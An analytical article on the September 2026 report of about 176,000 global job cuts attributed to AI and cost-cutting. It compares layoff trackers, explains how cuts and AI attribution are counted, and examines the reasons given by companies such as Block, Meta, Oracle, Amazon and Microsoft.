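# The September 2026 report of 176,000 global job cuts

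## What the Indian outlets reported in September 2026

In September 2026 Indian newspapers reported that employers around the world had cut about 176,000 jobs since January, and gave artificial intelligence (AI) and cost-cutting as the reasons. They wrote the figure as 1.76 lakh. A lakh is 100,000, and Indian outlets place commas to match, so 163,427 appears as 1,63,427. Companies cut jobs even in good years, but the claim that AI is a reason is newer and much harder to check than the number.

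The least detailed report appeared on 24 September in Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language daily in Kerala, in southern India. Its headline means roughly "1.76 lakh (176,000) people lost their jobs in nine months". The report covered the first nine months of 2026, although six days of that period remained. It said the job losses were in various parts of the world and that layoffs were continuing in other sectors as well as tech.

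Hindustan Times, one of India's large English-language dailies, had printed almost the same number three weeks earlier. Its *Over 175,000 tech jobs cut in 2026* (2026), published on 1 September, named Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Meta among the companies making cuts. *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, gave a total of 163,427 on 8 August. *AI revolution comes at a human cost* (Sandle, 2026) put the total above 226,000 by 28 November. If all four numbers come from one running count, as seems likely, the count rose by about 12,000 during August, hardly moved for most of September, and then rose by 50,000 in nine weeks. It is at least as plausible that Madhyamam printed a total that was already a few weeks old as that the count stalled in September.

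If the numbers share a source, the wording changed between reports. IANS wrote that technology companies had "announced" layoffs. Madhyamam left the word "tech" out of the total and wrote that people had "lost" their jobs. Both changes make the figure sound bigger and more final.

Madhyamam was right that the cuts went beyond tech. In August the national broadcaster NDTV reported that private banks had cut 13,000 jobs while opening new branches, and linked this to changes in how banks check documents and process transactions. The story is listed in *Ai Job*, NDTV's running index of its coverage. But the tracker behind the 176,000 figure probably covers technology companies and little else. The trade-press article *Is 2026 shaping up to be another year of mass layoffs?* (2026) had already reported nearly 160,000 announced cuts at more than 145 companies across industries in the first nine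 weeks of the year. A count that broad would have risen by more than 16,000 over the following six months.

NDTV's own coverage that summer suggests how easily layoffs can be labelled AI-related. On 4 July NDTV reported that tech layoffs in the first half of 2026 had exceeded those in all of 2025. The summary under the headline put "AI-related" tech layoffs at 1.28 lakh by 1 July, against 1.25 lakh layoffs in all of 2025. Five weeks later IANS reported AI as a factor in only 91,215 cuts, about 56% of its total. A cumulative count cannot fall, so either the two outlets defined "AI-related" differently or NDTV's summary applied the label to every tech layoff, whatever the reason. The second seems more likely, because the headline does not mention AI.

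Other Indian outlets gave fuller lists of causes that month, and lower totals. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) named cost control, corrections after the pandemic and growing use of AI, and counted 123,305 people laid off at 289 companies. Business Standard's *From Oracle to Amazon* (2026) gave a total of more than 128,000, and described companies that were restructuring while they raised their spending on AI. The phrase "AI and cost-cutting" doesn't distinguish between dismissing staff to pay for AI and dismissing them because AI now does their work.

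### What a job cut is, and who counts it

A hypothetical company announces 1,000 job cuts. It closes 300 vacant posts, dismisses 500 people, and never makes the other 200 cuts. Meanwhile, it hires 400 people for different work. A newspaper can report 1,000 jobs gone, although 500 people lost their jobs and the company's staff shrank by 100. None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things, and it is seldom clear from a headline total which one was counted.

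The 500 dismissals are layoffs because the employer ended the jobs for business reasons, not because of the workers' conduct. Other cases are less clear. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), on the blog of an engineers' society, counted 3,720 layoffs at Meta, some of them in rounds aimed at "low-performers", which sounds closer to a judgment on individuals. The News Minute's *Will AI replace me?* reported that Microsoft offered its US employees voluntary buyouts in 2026, its first ever. People who take a buyout leave by choice, at least formally. Employers also cut staff through attrition, by not replacing people who quit or retire. Boeing said in November that it would shed 5% of its commercial plane staff through a mix of layoffs and attrition, according to an agency report in NDTV's *Layoff* index.

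The 1,000 is an announced cut, a reduction that a company says it will make. Such a cut may take years, include empty posts, or never fully happen. In April Snap, the owner of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 employees and eliminated more than 300 unfilled roles, according to a report in NDTV's *Ai Job Cuts* index. Someone adding up job cuts could fairly count 1,000 or 1,300. At Microsoft's Xbox division in July, the headline figure was 3,200, but only 1,600 people were to leave that day and the rest over the following financial year, NDTV reported. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics spread 5,000 departures over three years and expected about 2,000 of them to come from attrition, according to IEEE ComSoc. When the airline airBaltic announced up to 700 cuts in October, it was still discussing the final number, according to a story in NDTV's *Layoffs* index.

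Checking whether a company made the job cuts it announced is difficult. Verizon's chief executive said in October 2025 that 13,000 employees would soon go. By the end of December the company had 10,300 fewer staff, IEEE ComSoc reported. The drop is consistent with Verizon having made most of the cuts by the new year, but it doesn't prove this, because resignations also lower the total and new hires raise it.

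Worldwide totals come from layoff trackers, which are websites or firms that add up cuts from press reports, company statements and official filings. No government office produces such a total. EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) showed how the sources varied within one small tally by NDTV's business channel. Amazon confirmed cuts in two units in October but released no totals, so the available figures came from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. eBay's filing gave the cuts as about 9% of its workforce, without a headcount, and Reuters calculated that this meant roughly 1,100 jobs. The October 2026 tally included the cuts at eBay and HubSpot, a software company, although both expected to complete most of them in the first quarter of 2027.

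Estimates also change before a company confirms anything. In March, Reuters cited sources who said Meta's planned layoffs could reach 20% of staff or more. By April, it was reporting an initial round of about 10%, or close to 8,000 people. NDTV's index includes both stories. A tracker that recorded the March figure and never updated it would have been off by thousands for Meta alone.

### What the AI label covers

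An AI-attributed cut is one for which the company or the press named AI as a reason, whether or not AI now does the work. Layoffs.fyi, the best-known tracker of tech layoffs, has a separate page for these cuts. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes any layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the aim was to free salary money for AI spending, replace workers with AI, or cope with a market that AI had disrupted. Only the second involves AI taking over the workers' tasks. In the third, customers may have gone to a rival whose product uses AI, and the dismissed workers' tasks may no longer have been worth doing.

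EconoTimes reported that AI was a stated reason in 33% of the tech layoff events tracked in 2026 by Roger Lee, who runs the site, up from 1% in 2024. It also reported that Lee said the largest of these cases did not establish that AI systems had taken over the dismissed employees' tasks. The 33% is a share of events, so a layoff of 20 people at a startup counts as much as one at Oracle. It is not comparable with IANS's 56%, which is a share of jobs.

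Layoffs with more than one stated reason are also hard to classify. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed roughly 700 people in May and cited both market volatility and AI, according to a report in NDTV's index. A tracker with one column for AI cannot divide the 700 between the two reasons. HubSpot's chief executive described a change of strategy that involved AI, but said that efficiency gains from AI had not driven the cuts. Those cuts could be counted as AI-attributed based on the first part of the statement, but not based on the second.

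*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), last updated on 2 October, counted more than 170,000 employees who had lost jobs in AI-related layoffs in 2026. It included cuts where a company disclosure, an earnings call or a major news report directly named AI or automation as a driver. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work, had linked 112,000 job losses to AI in 2026 by mid-August, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026). The six weeks or so between the dates could account for part of the difference, but the gap is still wide for two counts of what sounds like the same thing. The Irish Times called the evidence behind companies' claims patchy.

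### Jobs ended and jobs added

Gross job loss is the number of jobs that ended. Net job loss is that number minus the jobs that employers created over the same period. In the invented company, the gross loss is 500, excluding vacant posts, and the net loss is 100. Trackers measure gross loss, so they count the dismissals but not the 400 new hires.

India's software industry shows how much layoff figures can differ from net hiring. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services firm, announced in mid-2025 that it would cut about 12,200 jobs during the financial year. Over the first nine months of that year, India's top five IT companies together had net hiring of 17 people, by an estimate that The News Minute cited. The same companies had added almost 18,000 people in the same period a year earlier. Most of that drop didn't make headlines because jobs that companies never offer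 aren't counted as layoffs.

Net figures can also show losses. NDTV reported in September that Oracle's workforce fell by around 21,000, or 13%, in the financial year that ended in May 2026. That figure accounts for hiring, while the 176,000 leaves out any hiring that happened alongside the cuts. Neither figure shows why people left.

### Three explanations

There are three competing explanations for the cuts, and more than one can apply to the same company. The first is that AI now does work that people used to do, so companies need fewer people. NDTV reported that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave a similar explanation in May, when it cut more than 1,100 jobs and cited a surge in its own use of AI. The second is that companies are saving money, sometimes to pay for AI, and cite AI because it sounds better than cost-cutting. Critics call this "AI washing", and Fortune's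 *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026) discussed it alongside cuts at ASML and Amazon, both profitable, that looked more like routine staff reductions. The third is that companies are changing which roles they hire for, and people lose their jobs because the work "keeps mutating faster than people can retrain for it", as NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip* put it.

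## How the 176,000 was counted and why other counts differ

Whether the 176,000 supports any of these explanations depends on what the tracker counted. If it counted every layoff at tech companies, the total measures the size of the cuts but not their cause. If it counted only cuts that a company or a newspaper attributed to AI, a headline that gives AI as the reason only restates the criterion for inclusion. The best clue to which it counted is NDTV's comparison with earlier years, which put the 2026 total 70% above the total for 2025 and at eight times the total for 2024.

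### Working backwards from NDTV's comparisons

Dividing 176,000 by 1.7 gives about 104,000 cuts in 2025, and dividing it by 8 gives 22,000 in 2024. The tracker's count, whatever it included, was therefore almost five times as high in 2025 as in 2024.

Tech layoffs as a whole did not grow like that. According to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, Layoffs.fyi counted 152,922 people laid off at 551 companies in 2024 and 122,549 at 257 companies in 2025, a fall of about 20%. The 176,000 figure is 44% above the 2025 total but only 15% above the 2024 total. TradingPlatforms, a website that compares online trading services, counted 246,000 layoffs in 2025, according to Dayanand (2026), *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring*. Compared with that total, 176,000 would be a drop of 28%.

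NDTV may have compared the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of earlier years. That would make the 2025 number believable, because a tracker that ended the year at 122,549 could well have stood near 104,000 at the end of September. But it wouldn't explain the 2024 number, because reaching Layoffs.fyi's total for that year would have taken another 131,000 layoffs in the last three months, after only 22,000 in the first nine.

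Counts that include all job cuts in every industry are far too big to match the 176,000. Fortune (2026) reported that US employers alone announced about 760,000 cuts in 2024 and 1.2 million in 2025, by Challenger's count.

Only 1% of the tech layoff events on Layoffs.fyi in 2024 had AI as a stated reason. From such a small base, the number of cuts attributed to AI could have grown fivefold in a year. That growth may partly reflect a change in the reasons companies give. A company that cut 1,000 jobs in 2024 and blamed high interest rates might cut another 1,000 in 2026 and cite AI, which would add 1,000 to the AI count although the company was cutting no faster than before.

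### The Programs.com list

The most likely source is the list that Fabio Duarte keeps on Programs.com, a website that helps people choose degree courses. By 2 October, Duarte had counted 172,871 AI-related cuts at 37 companies for 2026, compared with 150,606 for 2025 and 42,698 for 2024. The 2026 total is within 2% of 176,000. The list covers finance, logistics, consulting and retail as well as tech, which would explain why Madhyamam left the word "tech" out of its total, and Madhyamam was right to do so if this was the source.

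But the comparisons with earlier years don't match. Duarte's total for 2026 was 15% higher than for 2025 and four times the total for 2024, while NDTV reported a 70% increase over 2025 and eight times the total for 2024.

If NDTV took its numbers from an earlier version of the list, Duarte must have changed all three totals before 2 October, raising 2025 by about 47,000 and 2024 by about 21,000 and lowering 2026 by about 3,000. Two large entries could account for nearly all of the growth. Duarte's list includes the delivery company UPS, which Fortune (2025) reported cut 48,000 jobs in 2025. His total for 2024 includes a target of 20,000 cuts at the bank Citigroup. Without these two entries, the list would total about 102,600 cuts for 2025 and 22,700 for 2024. Then 176,000 would be 72% above the 2025 total and 7.8 times the 2024 total, which a journalist could have rounded to 70% and eightfold.

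The numbers fit closely, but the calculation was made after the fact. Duarte names 11 companies with at least 10,000 AI-related cuts each, so there are many combinations of large entries to try removing, and some would bring the totals close to almost any target. Removing Citigroup is the more convincing of the two, because no other single entry for 2024 is big enough. The next largest was Dell, with 12,500. No version of the list with 176,000, 70% and eightfold has turned up, so the link to Programs.com is an inference.

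A tracker's running total can fall when someone corrects or removes an entry, which may explain why the Programs.com total went from 176,000 in September to 172,871 in October. Layoffs.fyi's total seems to have fallen the same summer. AlgeriaTech (2026) reported it as 125,759 people at 264 companies on 6 August, and about four weeks later Free Press Journal reported 123,305 people at 289 companies. Either one of the outlets copied a number wrongly, or Layoffs.fyi removed more job cuts than it added, even as the number of companies rose by 25. A correction of about 3,000 at Programs.com would be similar in size.

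The main alternative explanation is that the 176,000 is a count of tech layoffs. Hindustan Times reported "over 175,000" on 1 September, which is close to the series published by TrueUp, a job-search site for tech workers. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) gives TrueUp's total as 196,349 on 23 October. If the total rose steadily between those dates, it would have reached 176,000 in the first week of September and about 184,000 by the 24th, when Madhyamam published. A tech total of 176,000 would therefore have been about three weeks old by then.

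In that case NDTV must have taken the total from one source and the comparisons from another, because no count of all tech layoffs gives an eightfold rise. Such mix-ups happen, but the comparisons are still better evidence of the source than the total is. Any running count that ends the year above 176,000 passes that number at some point, so a matching total is weak evidence, whereas very few counts grew almost fivefold between 2024 and 2025.

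Indian outlets were also reporting totals like this well before September. *From Oracle To Meta* (Ziyauddin, 2026), published on the news site NewsX on 20 May, reported that AI-driven restructuring had affected 1.5 lakh (150,000) employees across industries. A single count could plausibly have risen from 150,000 in May to 176,000 in September. But the article names Tata Consultancy Services among the companies, and that company's big cut dates from mid-2025, so the 150,000 may cover more than one year.

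### What gets onto the list

Duarte counts each cut in the year the company announced it. Where a company cut jobs in several rounds, Duarte splits the entry by round. If a company plans to meet a target over several years, Duarte counts the whole target in the year of the announcement.

Amazon's entry shows how much the yearly rise depends on these rules. Duarte puts 14,000 of the company's 30,000 cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Someone else could reasonably treat the two rounds as one restructuring and date it by the second. That would move 14,000 cuts into 2026, bringing the totals to 186,871 for 2026 and 136,606 for 2025. The yearly rise would then be about 37% instead of 15%.

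Even so, moving cuts between years cannot produce NDTV's numbers. To get a rise of 70% that way, Duarte would have to move about 31,000 cuts from 2025 into 2026, which would bring the 2026 total to about 204,000. An earlier version with both 176,000 and 70% must have lacked some of the 2025 cuts that are in the October version.

The rule for multi-year targets matters most in 2024, when Citigroup's 20,000 cuts made up 47% of the total. The 2026 total is about four times the 2024 total if Citigroup is included, and 7.6 times if it is left out. If Duarte had instead spread the 20,000 over the years in which the bank planned to make the cuts, the multiple would be between the two.

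This sensitivity comes from the small number of companies involved. The 37 companies in the 2026 total average about 4,700 cuts each, compared with about 430 for the 289 companies in Layoffs.fyi's early September count. By Duarte's figures, more than 60% of the people affected worked for employers with at least 100,000 staff. The list is therefore mostly a record of what executives at very large companies have said about their layoffs, and it will miss cases such as a startup that replaced eight of its ten support staff without announcing it.

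It also includes companies that arguably don't meet Duarte's own rule for what counts as AI-related. The entry for ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, lists 1,700 cuts. It mentions that ASML announced record orders thanks to the AI boom, and quotes the finance chief on making changes "at a moment of strength". Neither mentions AI as a reason for the cuts, and the boom was, if anything, bringing ASML more work. The entry for Accenture, a consulting firm, lists 11,000 cuts and quotes the chief executive on staff the firm could not retrain in time. That quote is about skills, and it fits at least as well with the view that companies are changing which roles they hire for.

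Duarte's total may still be roughly right, since ASML accounts for only 1% of it. But the list has no independent check, and its publisher, Programs.com, has an interest in the subject because it promotes degree courses, including many in AI. The list opens with a warning that more people than ever could lose their jobs to AI. Websites often publish statistics like these because journalists will cite them.

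### Counts of tech layoffs

Layoffs.fyi has the lowest of the widely cited totals. Its count was 116,739 in early June, according to IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026), and had risen by less than 7,000 when Free Press Journal reported it in early September. Shelke's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026), published in the Marathi daily Pudhari in late October, gave a total of over 134,000, which fits the same series. Shelke put the average at 459 jobs a day, which implies a period of about 292 days, so the total probably dates from around 20 October.

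TradingPlatforms had much higher numbers. ITEdgeNews (2026) described TradingPlatforms' method as combining TrueUp's data, reports from the technology news site TechCrunch, and WARN notices, which US employers must file before large layoffs. WARN notices include cuts that no journalist wrote about. But one layoff can appear as a press report, a TrueUp entry and a filing in each of several states. If these are not recognised as the same event, the layoff is counted more than once, and a few large duplicates make the total too high by thousands.

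The broad definition of "tech" also adds to the total, since it includes online shops and outsourcing firms. The breakdown IANS published in August had 37,492 cuts in cloud computing and online software, 22,633 in e-commerce and marketplaces, 16,756 in IT services and 13,592 in social media. All of the trackers classify by employer, not occupation, so they would count a recruiter laid off by Meta but not a programmer laid off by a bank. As Gonzales pointed out, TrueUp's 196,349 includes people in non-technical jobs, as well as cuts that companies had announced but not yet made.

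The TradingPlatforms numbers are inconsistent in ways that suggest hurried work, by the site or by the outlets that reported them. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) gave 156,975 cuts for the first half of the year and projected 290,842 for all of 2026 at the same pace. Doubling the first number gives 313,950. The projection is correct only if the 156,975 cuts took 197 days, which would end the "first half" on 16 July. The same article also gave a worldwide total of 160,377 for 2026, presumably because it mixed two updates. Oracle's cuts were 25,754 in one account of the TradingPlatforms data and 25,254 in another a few weeks later, a difference of one digit.

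The figures by country have a similar problem. IANS reported 660 enterprise software layoffs in Israel, at two companies. One was Monday.com, which planned to cut roughly 620 jobs worldwide. The other seems to be Darrow, a legal software company that cut 60 people, 40 of them in Israel, according to ITEdgeNews. The total of 660 matches Monday.com's worldwide cuts plus only Darrow's Israeli cuts. These numbers are small, but the same inconsistency at a company the size of Oracle or Amazon would make any claim about which country lost the jobs unreliable.

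Some trackers also use data from other trackers. TradingPlatforms uses TrueUp's data, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. IEEE ComSoc reported a count of 184,000 layoffs in 2025 through 21 October, which drew on WARN notices, TrueUp, TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi. A layoff that appears in three trackers may come from a single press report.

Despite this overlap, the trackers differ on whether 2026 was much worse than 2025, so any headline about year-on-year growth depends heavily on which tracker it uses. If the layoffs of 2025 fell evenly over the year, Layoffs.fyi's total on 6 August 2026 was about 72% ahead of the 2025 pace, while the TradingPlatforms total two days later was only 10% ahead. Most of this gap comes from 2025, when TradingPlatforms counted twice as many layoffs as Layoffs.fyi. By August 2026 it had only 30% more. A fixed difference in definitions would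 produce a steadier ratio, so at least one of the trackers has probably changed how it counts, or one of them missed or double-counted something large in 2025.

The table compares the counts behind the 2026 headlines, with the latest total available for each.

| Tracker | Who runs it | Latest 2026 total | Sectors | Sources | Multi-year plans | AI-attribution rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs.com | Fabio Duarte, for a guide to degree courses | 172,871 on 2 October (Duarte), AI-related cuts only | All industries | Company disclosures, earnings calls, major press reports | Whole target goes in the year of announcement | Someone directly named AI or automation as a driver |
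| Layoffs.fyi | Roger Lee | Over 134,000 around 20 October (Shelke; tracker inferred) | Tech companies | Company statements, press reports, readers' tips | Unclear | Company or press named AI, including cuts to pay for AI (Lee) |
| TradingPlatforms | A website that compares online trading services | 163,427 on 8 August (IANS) | Tech companies, including e-commerce and IT services | TrueUp, TechCrunch, WARN notices | Unclear | Restructuring, automation or organisational change linked to AI |
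| TrueUp | A job-search site for tech workers | 196,349 on 23 October (Gonzales) | Tech companies, including non-technical jobs | Reported layoffs | Includes announced cuts; rule for later years unclear | Total covers all reasons |
| Tracker unclear | Unclear | Over 226,000 on 28 November (Sandle) | Tech companies | Unclear | Unclear | Almost half linked to AI |

The 226,000 cannot be from Layoffs.fyi, because its count would have had to rise by about 92,000 in less than six weeks. It could be a later total from TradingPlatforms or TrueUp. If it is TrueUp's, the daily pace of new cuts doubled after 23 October, from about 410 to about 820. That could happen if one or two very large companies announced cuts in November. Sandle mentioned reports that the software company SAP was considering 10,000 cuts, though these shouldn't be in any total yet.

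### How much of the tech total is about AI

The 56% AI share that IANS reported in August came from TradingPlatforms, which defines AI-related layoffs broadly. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) described the category as AI restructuring, automation or "strategic AI pivots". A company that closes a profitable product line and uses the money to hire AI researchers has made a strategic AI pivot, even though it hasn't automated anyone's work.

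Four companies made up 76% of the 90,065 AI-linked cuts in the July version of the count. Compare the Cloud reported 25,754 at Oracle, 17,094 at Amazon, 15,000 at the IT services firm Cognizant and 10,400 at Meta. Reclassifying Oracle's cuts as not AI-linked would lower the AI share of all tech cuts from 56% to 40%, and reclassifying all four companies' cuts would lower it to 14%. So the claim that AI was behind more than half of tech layoffs depends on how a few companies explained their cuts, and on whether those explanations are credible.

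Earlier counts linked a smaller share of cuts to AI, but they also described that link more narrowly. IEEE ComSoc's figure for 2025 was 27.3%, under a headline about AI replacing workers. Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees* (2026) cited Nikkei Asia's figure that 37,638 of 78,557 cuts from January to April 2026, or 47.9%, were attributed to a reduced need for human workers because of AI and workflow automation. Part of the rise from 27% to 48% to 56% may come from the category getting wider, and part from companies mentioning AI more often, so the series may overstate how fast AI is replacing workers. Between the July and August versions of the TradingPlatforms count, the total grew by 3,050 and the AI-linked part by 1,150, or 38% of the new cuts, so the share wasn't climbing steadily even within one tracker.

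The AI-only totals differ even more than the totals for all tech layoffs. Duarte's count in October was 172,871, nearly twice the 91,215 that TradingPlatforms had in August. The gap is partly because Duarte's count came two months later and partly because it includes banks, delivery firms and law firms, which a tech tracker leaves out. The Irish Times reported that Challenger had linked 112,000 cuts to AI by mid-August, a total between the other two. If the 176,000 is an AI-attributed count, it is at the high end of the range.

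### How large the figure is

US employers made 1.9 million layoffs and discharges and 5.5 million hires in March 2026, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in Gallup's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026). At that rate, nine months would bring about 17 million layoffs and discharges in the US alone, and 176,000 is about 1% of that. In March, US employers laid off or discharged 176,000 people about every three days and hired about that many every day.

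The comparison is rough. Discharges include people fired for their conduct, while the trackers are meant to count only cuts made for business reasons. March may not have been a typical month. The 176,000 is also a worldwide number. If the US share was between two thirds, as in IEEE ComSoc's count for 2025, and three quarters, as in the Nikkei Asia figures for early 2026, the US cuts would be about 0.7 to 0.8% of the 17 million. Excluding people fired for their conduct would raise that percentage, but not by enough to make the 176,000 a large part of US job losses.

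Trackers miss most layoffs, which happen a few at a time at employers that reporters don't cover. In Gallup's survey for the first quarter of 2026, about 21% of US employees said their employer was letting people go and shrinking, and 34% said it was hiring and expanding. Duarte's total for 2026 came from 37 companies.

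## The companies behind the total and the reasons they gave

Six companies account for about half of the tech job cuts in the first half of 2026. When TradingPlatforms put the tech total at 153,965 on 2 July, Dayanand listed the largest entries: 25,754 cuts at Oracle, about 16,000 at Amazon, up to 15,000 at Cognizant, around 10,400 at Meta and about 5,500 at Microsoft. Adding roughly 4,000 at Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, brings the sum to about 76,700, which would be 44% of the 176,000.

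Oracle and Cognizant account for more than half of that sum, and their figures have the weakest support. Oracle did not disclose how many people it laid off, and 15,000 is the upper limit of Cognizant's plan.

The companies gave four kinds of reasons for the cuts: AI does the work, the money is going to AI investment, there were too many layers of management, and business was weak. Several companies gave more than one.

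### Block's claim that AI does the work

On 26 February Block announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, a cut of about 40%. Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's business was still growing, with gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 up 24% from a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast for 2026.

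But Block was already cutting jobs before Dorsey gave this reason. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported on 7 February, in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, that the company was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) dated the restructuring to 2024 and noted that Block's stock had lagged. Over the same period, Block invested heavily in AI tools, including an in-house agent called Goose that drafts emails and automates workflows. Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, told Fortune (2026) that the cut was part of "a two-year journey". This history is consistent with the tools gradually making people unnecessary, but also with Block wanting a smaller staff all along and finding in AI a reason that investors would like.

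Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made a more specific claim when it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in February. *Major layoffs of 2026* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Salesforce said AI had reduced the number of support cases, so it no longer needed to refill some support engineering posts. But the cuts Mullick listed were in areas such as marketing, product management, data analytics and the company's AI unit. The AI explanation fits the posts Salesforce left empty better than the jobs it cut.

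### Meta, Oracle and the cost of AI

Meta's largest round came on 20 May, when it laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, had announced the cut in a memo on 23 April. She wrote that it would make the company more efficient and "offset the other investments we're making". A Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo to the US broadcaster NPR, whose story OPB published as *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Meta also dropped plans to fill 6,000 open roles.

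Gale did not name the investments in that sentence, but Meta's biggest were in AI. *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company's capital spending for the year could be double that of 2025. Quartz (2026) reported that the units facing cuts in May included recruiting, sales, global operations, the Facebook social division and Reality Labs, which makes headsets. It also reported that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said AI was changing too fast for the company to forecast its ideal headcount, which does not mean that AI had taken over the work of 8,000 people.

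The 10,400 in TradingPlatforms' count also includes layoffs at Reality Labs in January, across five divisions in March, and a smaller round at two California sites after May. Meta's staff numbers suggest this total is about right. Meta reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 and 75,472 on 30 June (Meta, 2026). The June number still included about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs. Without them, Meta had roughly 67,500 employees, a net fall of about 11,400 since December.

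Oracle's number is much harder to check. In March, news reports put its layoffs anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026). Engadget took its number from Oracle's annual filing, which showed the workforce fell by 21,000, to 141,000, in the year to 31 May. But that is a net figure, and Oracle did not reveal how many employees the restructuring affected, according to HRD's *Oracle's workforce down 21,000 amid AI-driven restructuring*.

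The layoffs were large. Oracle spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs during the year, up from $374 million the year before, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026). But TradingPlatforms' count of 25,754 is hard to reconcile with the filing. Excluding a later round of about 600 in Romania, the count is about 4,000 higher than the fall in staff. For both figures to be right, Oracle must have hired about 4,000 more people than left by choice, or still had thousands of dismissed staff on its books at the end of May, as Meta did a month later.

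The filings show which kinds of work shrank. Oracle had 50,000 people in research and development in May 2025, and Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports 43,000 a year later, the largest fall in absolute terms. Sales and marketing shrank by 19%, from 31,000 to 25,000, and services by 8%, from 37,000 to 34,000. These are not mainly the routine support jobs that people tend to associate with automation.

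Oracle listed many reasons for its restructuring in the filing, including management changes, product changes, performance issues and acquisitions. It added that adopting AI "across our operations" had already reduced its workforce and might continue to do so. The statement is probably true, since Oracle has legal reasons to be careful in a filing, but it would be true even if AI accounted for only a few hundred of the 21,000.

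The link between Oracle's job cuts and the cost of AI comes mostly from the press. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that the cuts were part of a wider pattern of tech companies reducing staff to offset AI expenses, and that some targeted roles Oracle expected to need less because of AI. That expectation is not evidence that AI has already reduced the need for those roles. Reuters asked Oracle for comment in June and got no response.

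### Amazon's management layers

Amazon announced about 16,000 corporate job cuts on 28 January, after 14,000 in October 2025. The two rounds together came to about 2% of its staff of more than 1.5 million. DW, the German broadcaster, noted that most of those employees work in warehouses, so the share of office staff was much higher. Mullick put that share at roughly 10%, presumably for both rounds combined, and named the cloud business, Alexa, Prime Video, devices and advertising among the divisions affected.

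In a message to staff about the January cuts, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, wrote that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy" (Amazon, 2026). She did not mention AI. Her message about the October round, also published by Amazon, gave the same reason and two more. She wrote that Amazon was moving resources to its "biggest bets", and that it needed a leaner organisation to keep up because AI let companies innovate much faster. She did not claim that AI was doing the work of the people who were leaving.

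Amazon had been more direct on other occasions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) reported that the company had said it planned to replace corporate workers with generative AI. The article also cited the growth of Amazon's workforce during the pandemic as a cause.

Duarte's list counts both rounds as AI-related, citing Galetti's October explanation. It therefore includes the 16,000 January cuts, about 9% of its 2026 total, because of a reason she gave for the previous round. TradingPlatforms also classed Amazon's cuts as AI-linked, even though its own analyst, Stanislava Savisheva, told Gulf News that Amazon "went out of its way" to attribute the January cuts to bureaucracy and management structure. Without Amazon, the share of all tech cuts that TradingPlatforms links to AI would fall from 56% to about 45%.

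Some of Amazon's cuts may also appear twice in layoff lists. Mullick lists 2,200 cuts in Washington state in February separately, based on a state filing, but they are probably part of the 16,000. The first of the Washington employees were due to leave in April. In January Amazon had given most of its US staff 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and that period would also end in late April.

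Amazon made other cuts for largely unrelated reasons. Dayanand reported that the company filed notice of about 600 job cuts at a Florida warehouse it was converting to another use. Amazon expected around 1,000 jobs to return when the site reopened in 2028.

### Microsoft's games business

On 6 July Microsoft announced that it was eliminating about 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of its staff. TradingPlatforms listed 5,500, a figure from earlier reports that Microsoft had not confirmed. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, told employees in *The latest in our company transformation* that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI". She also wrote that AI could now automate some everyday tasks. She said most of the cuts were in Xbox and the commercial business, where Microsoft was reorganising so that its engineers would work more closely with customers.

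Asha Sharma, who runs Xbox, gave financial reasons for the division's job cuts. She told staff that its profit margins were between a third and a tenth of those at comparable businesses and that the cost of console parts was soaring, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026). Fox Business' *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'* reported that Sharma also said years of heavy spending on games and subscriptions had not brought the growth Microsoft expected.

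The 3,200 planned Xbox cuts amount to about a fifth of the division, according to TechCentral.ie's *Xbox blasted with 20% staff reduction in latest round of Microsoft layoffs* (2026). The Associated Press included only the first 1,600 of them in Microsoft's 4,800 cuts, so if the rest are extra, Microsoft's total is 6,400. The total would have been higher without other measures. Coleman wrote that the company had moved more than 4,000 people into new roles over the previous year, and that over 30% of eligible employees had accepted voluntary retirement.

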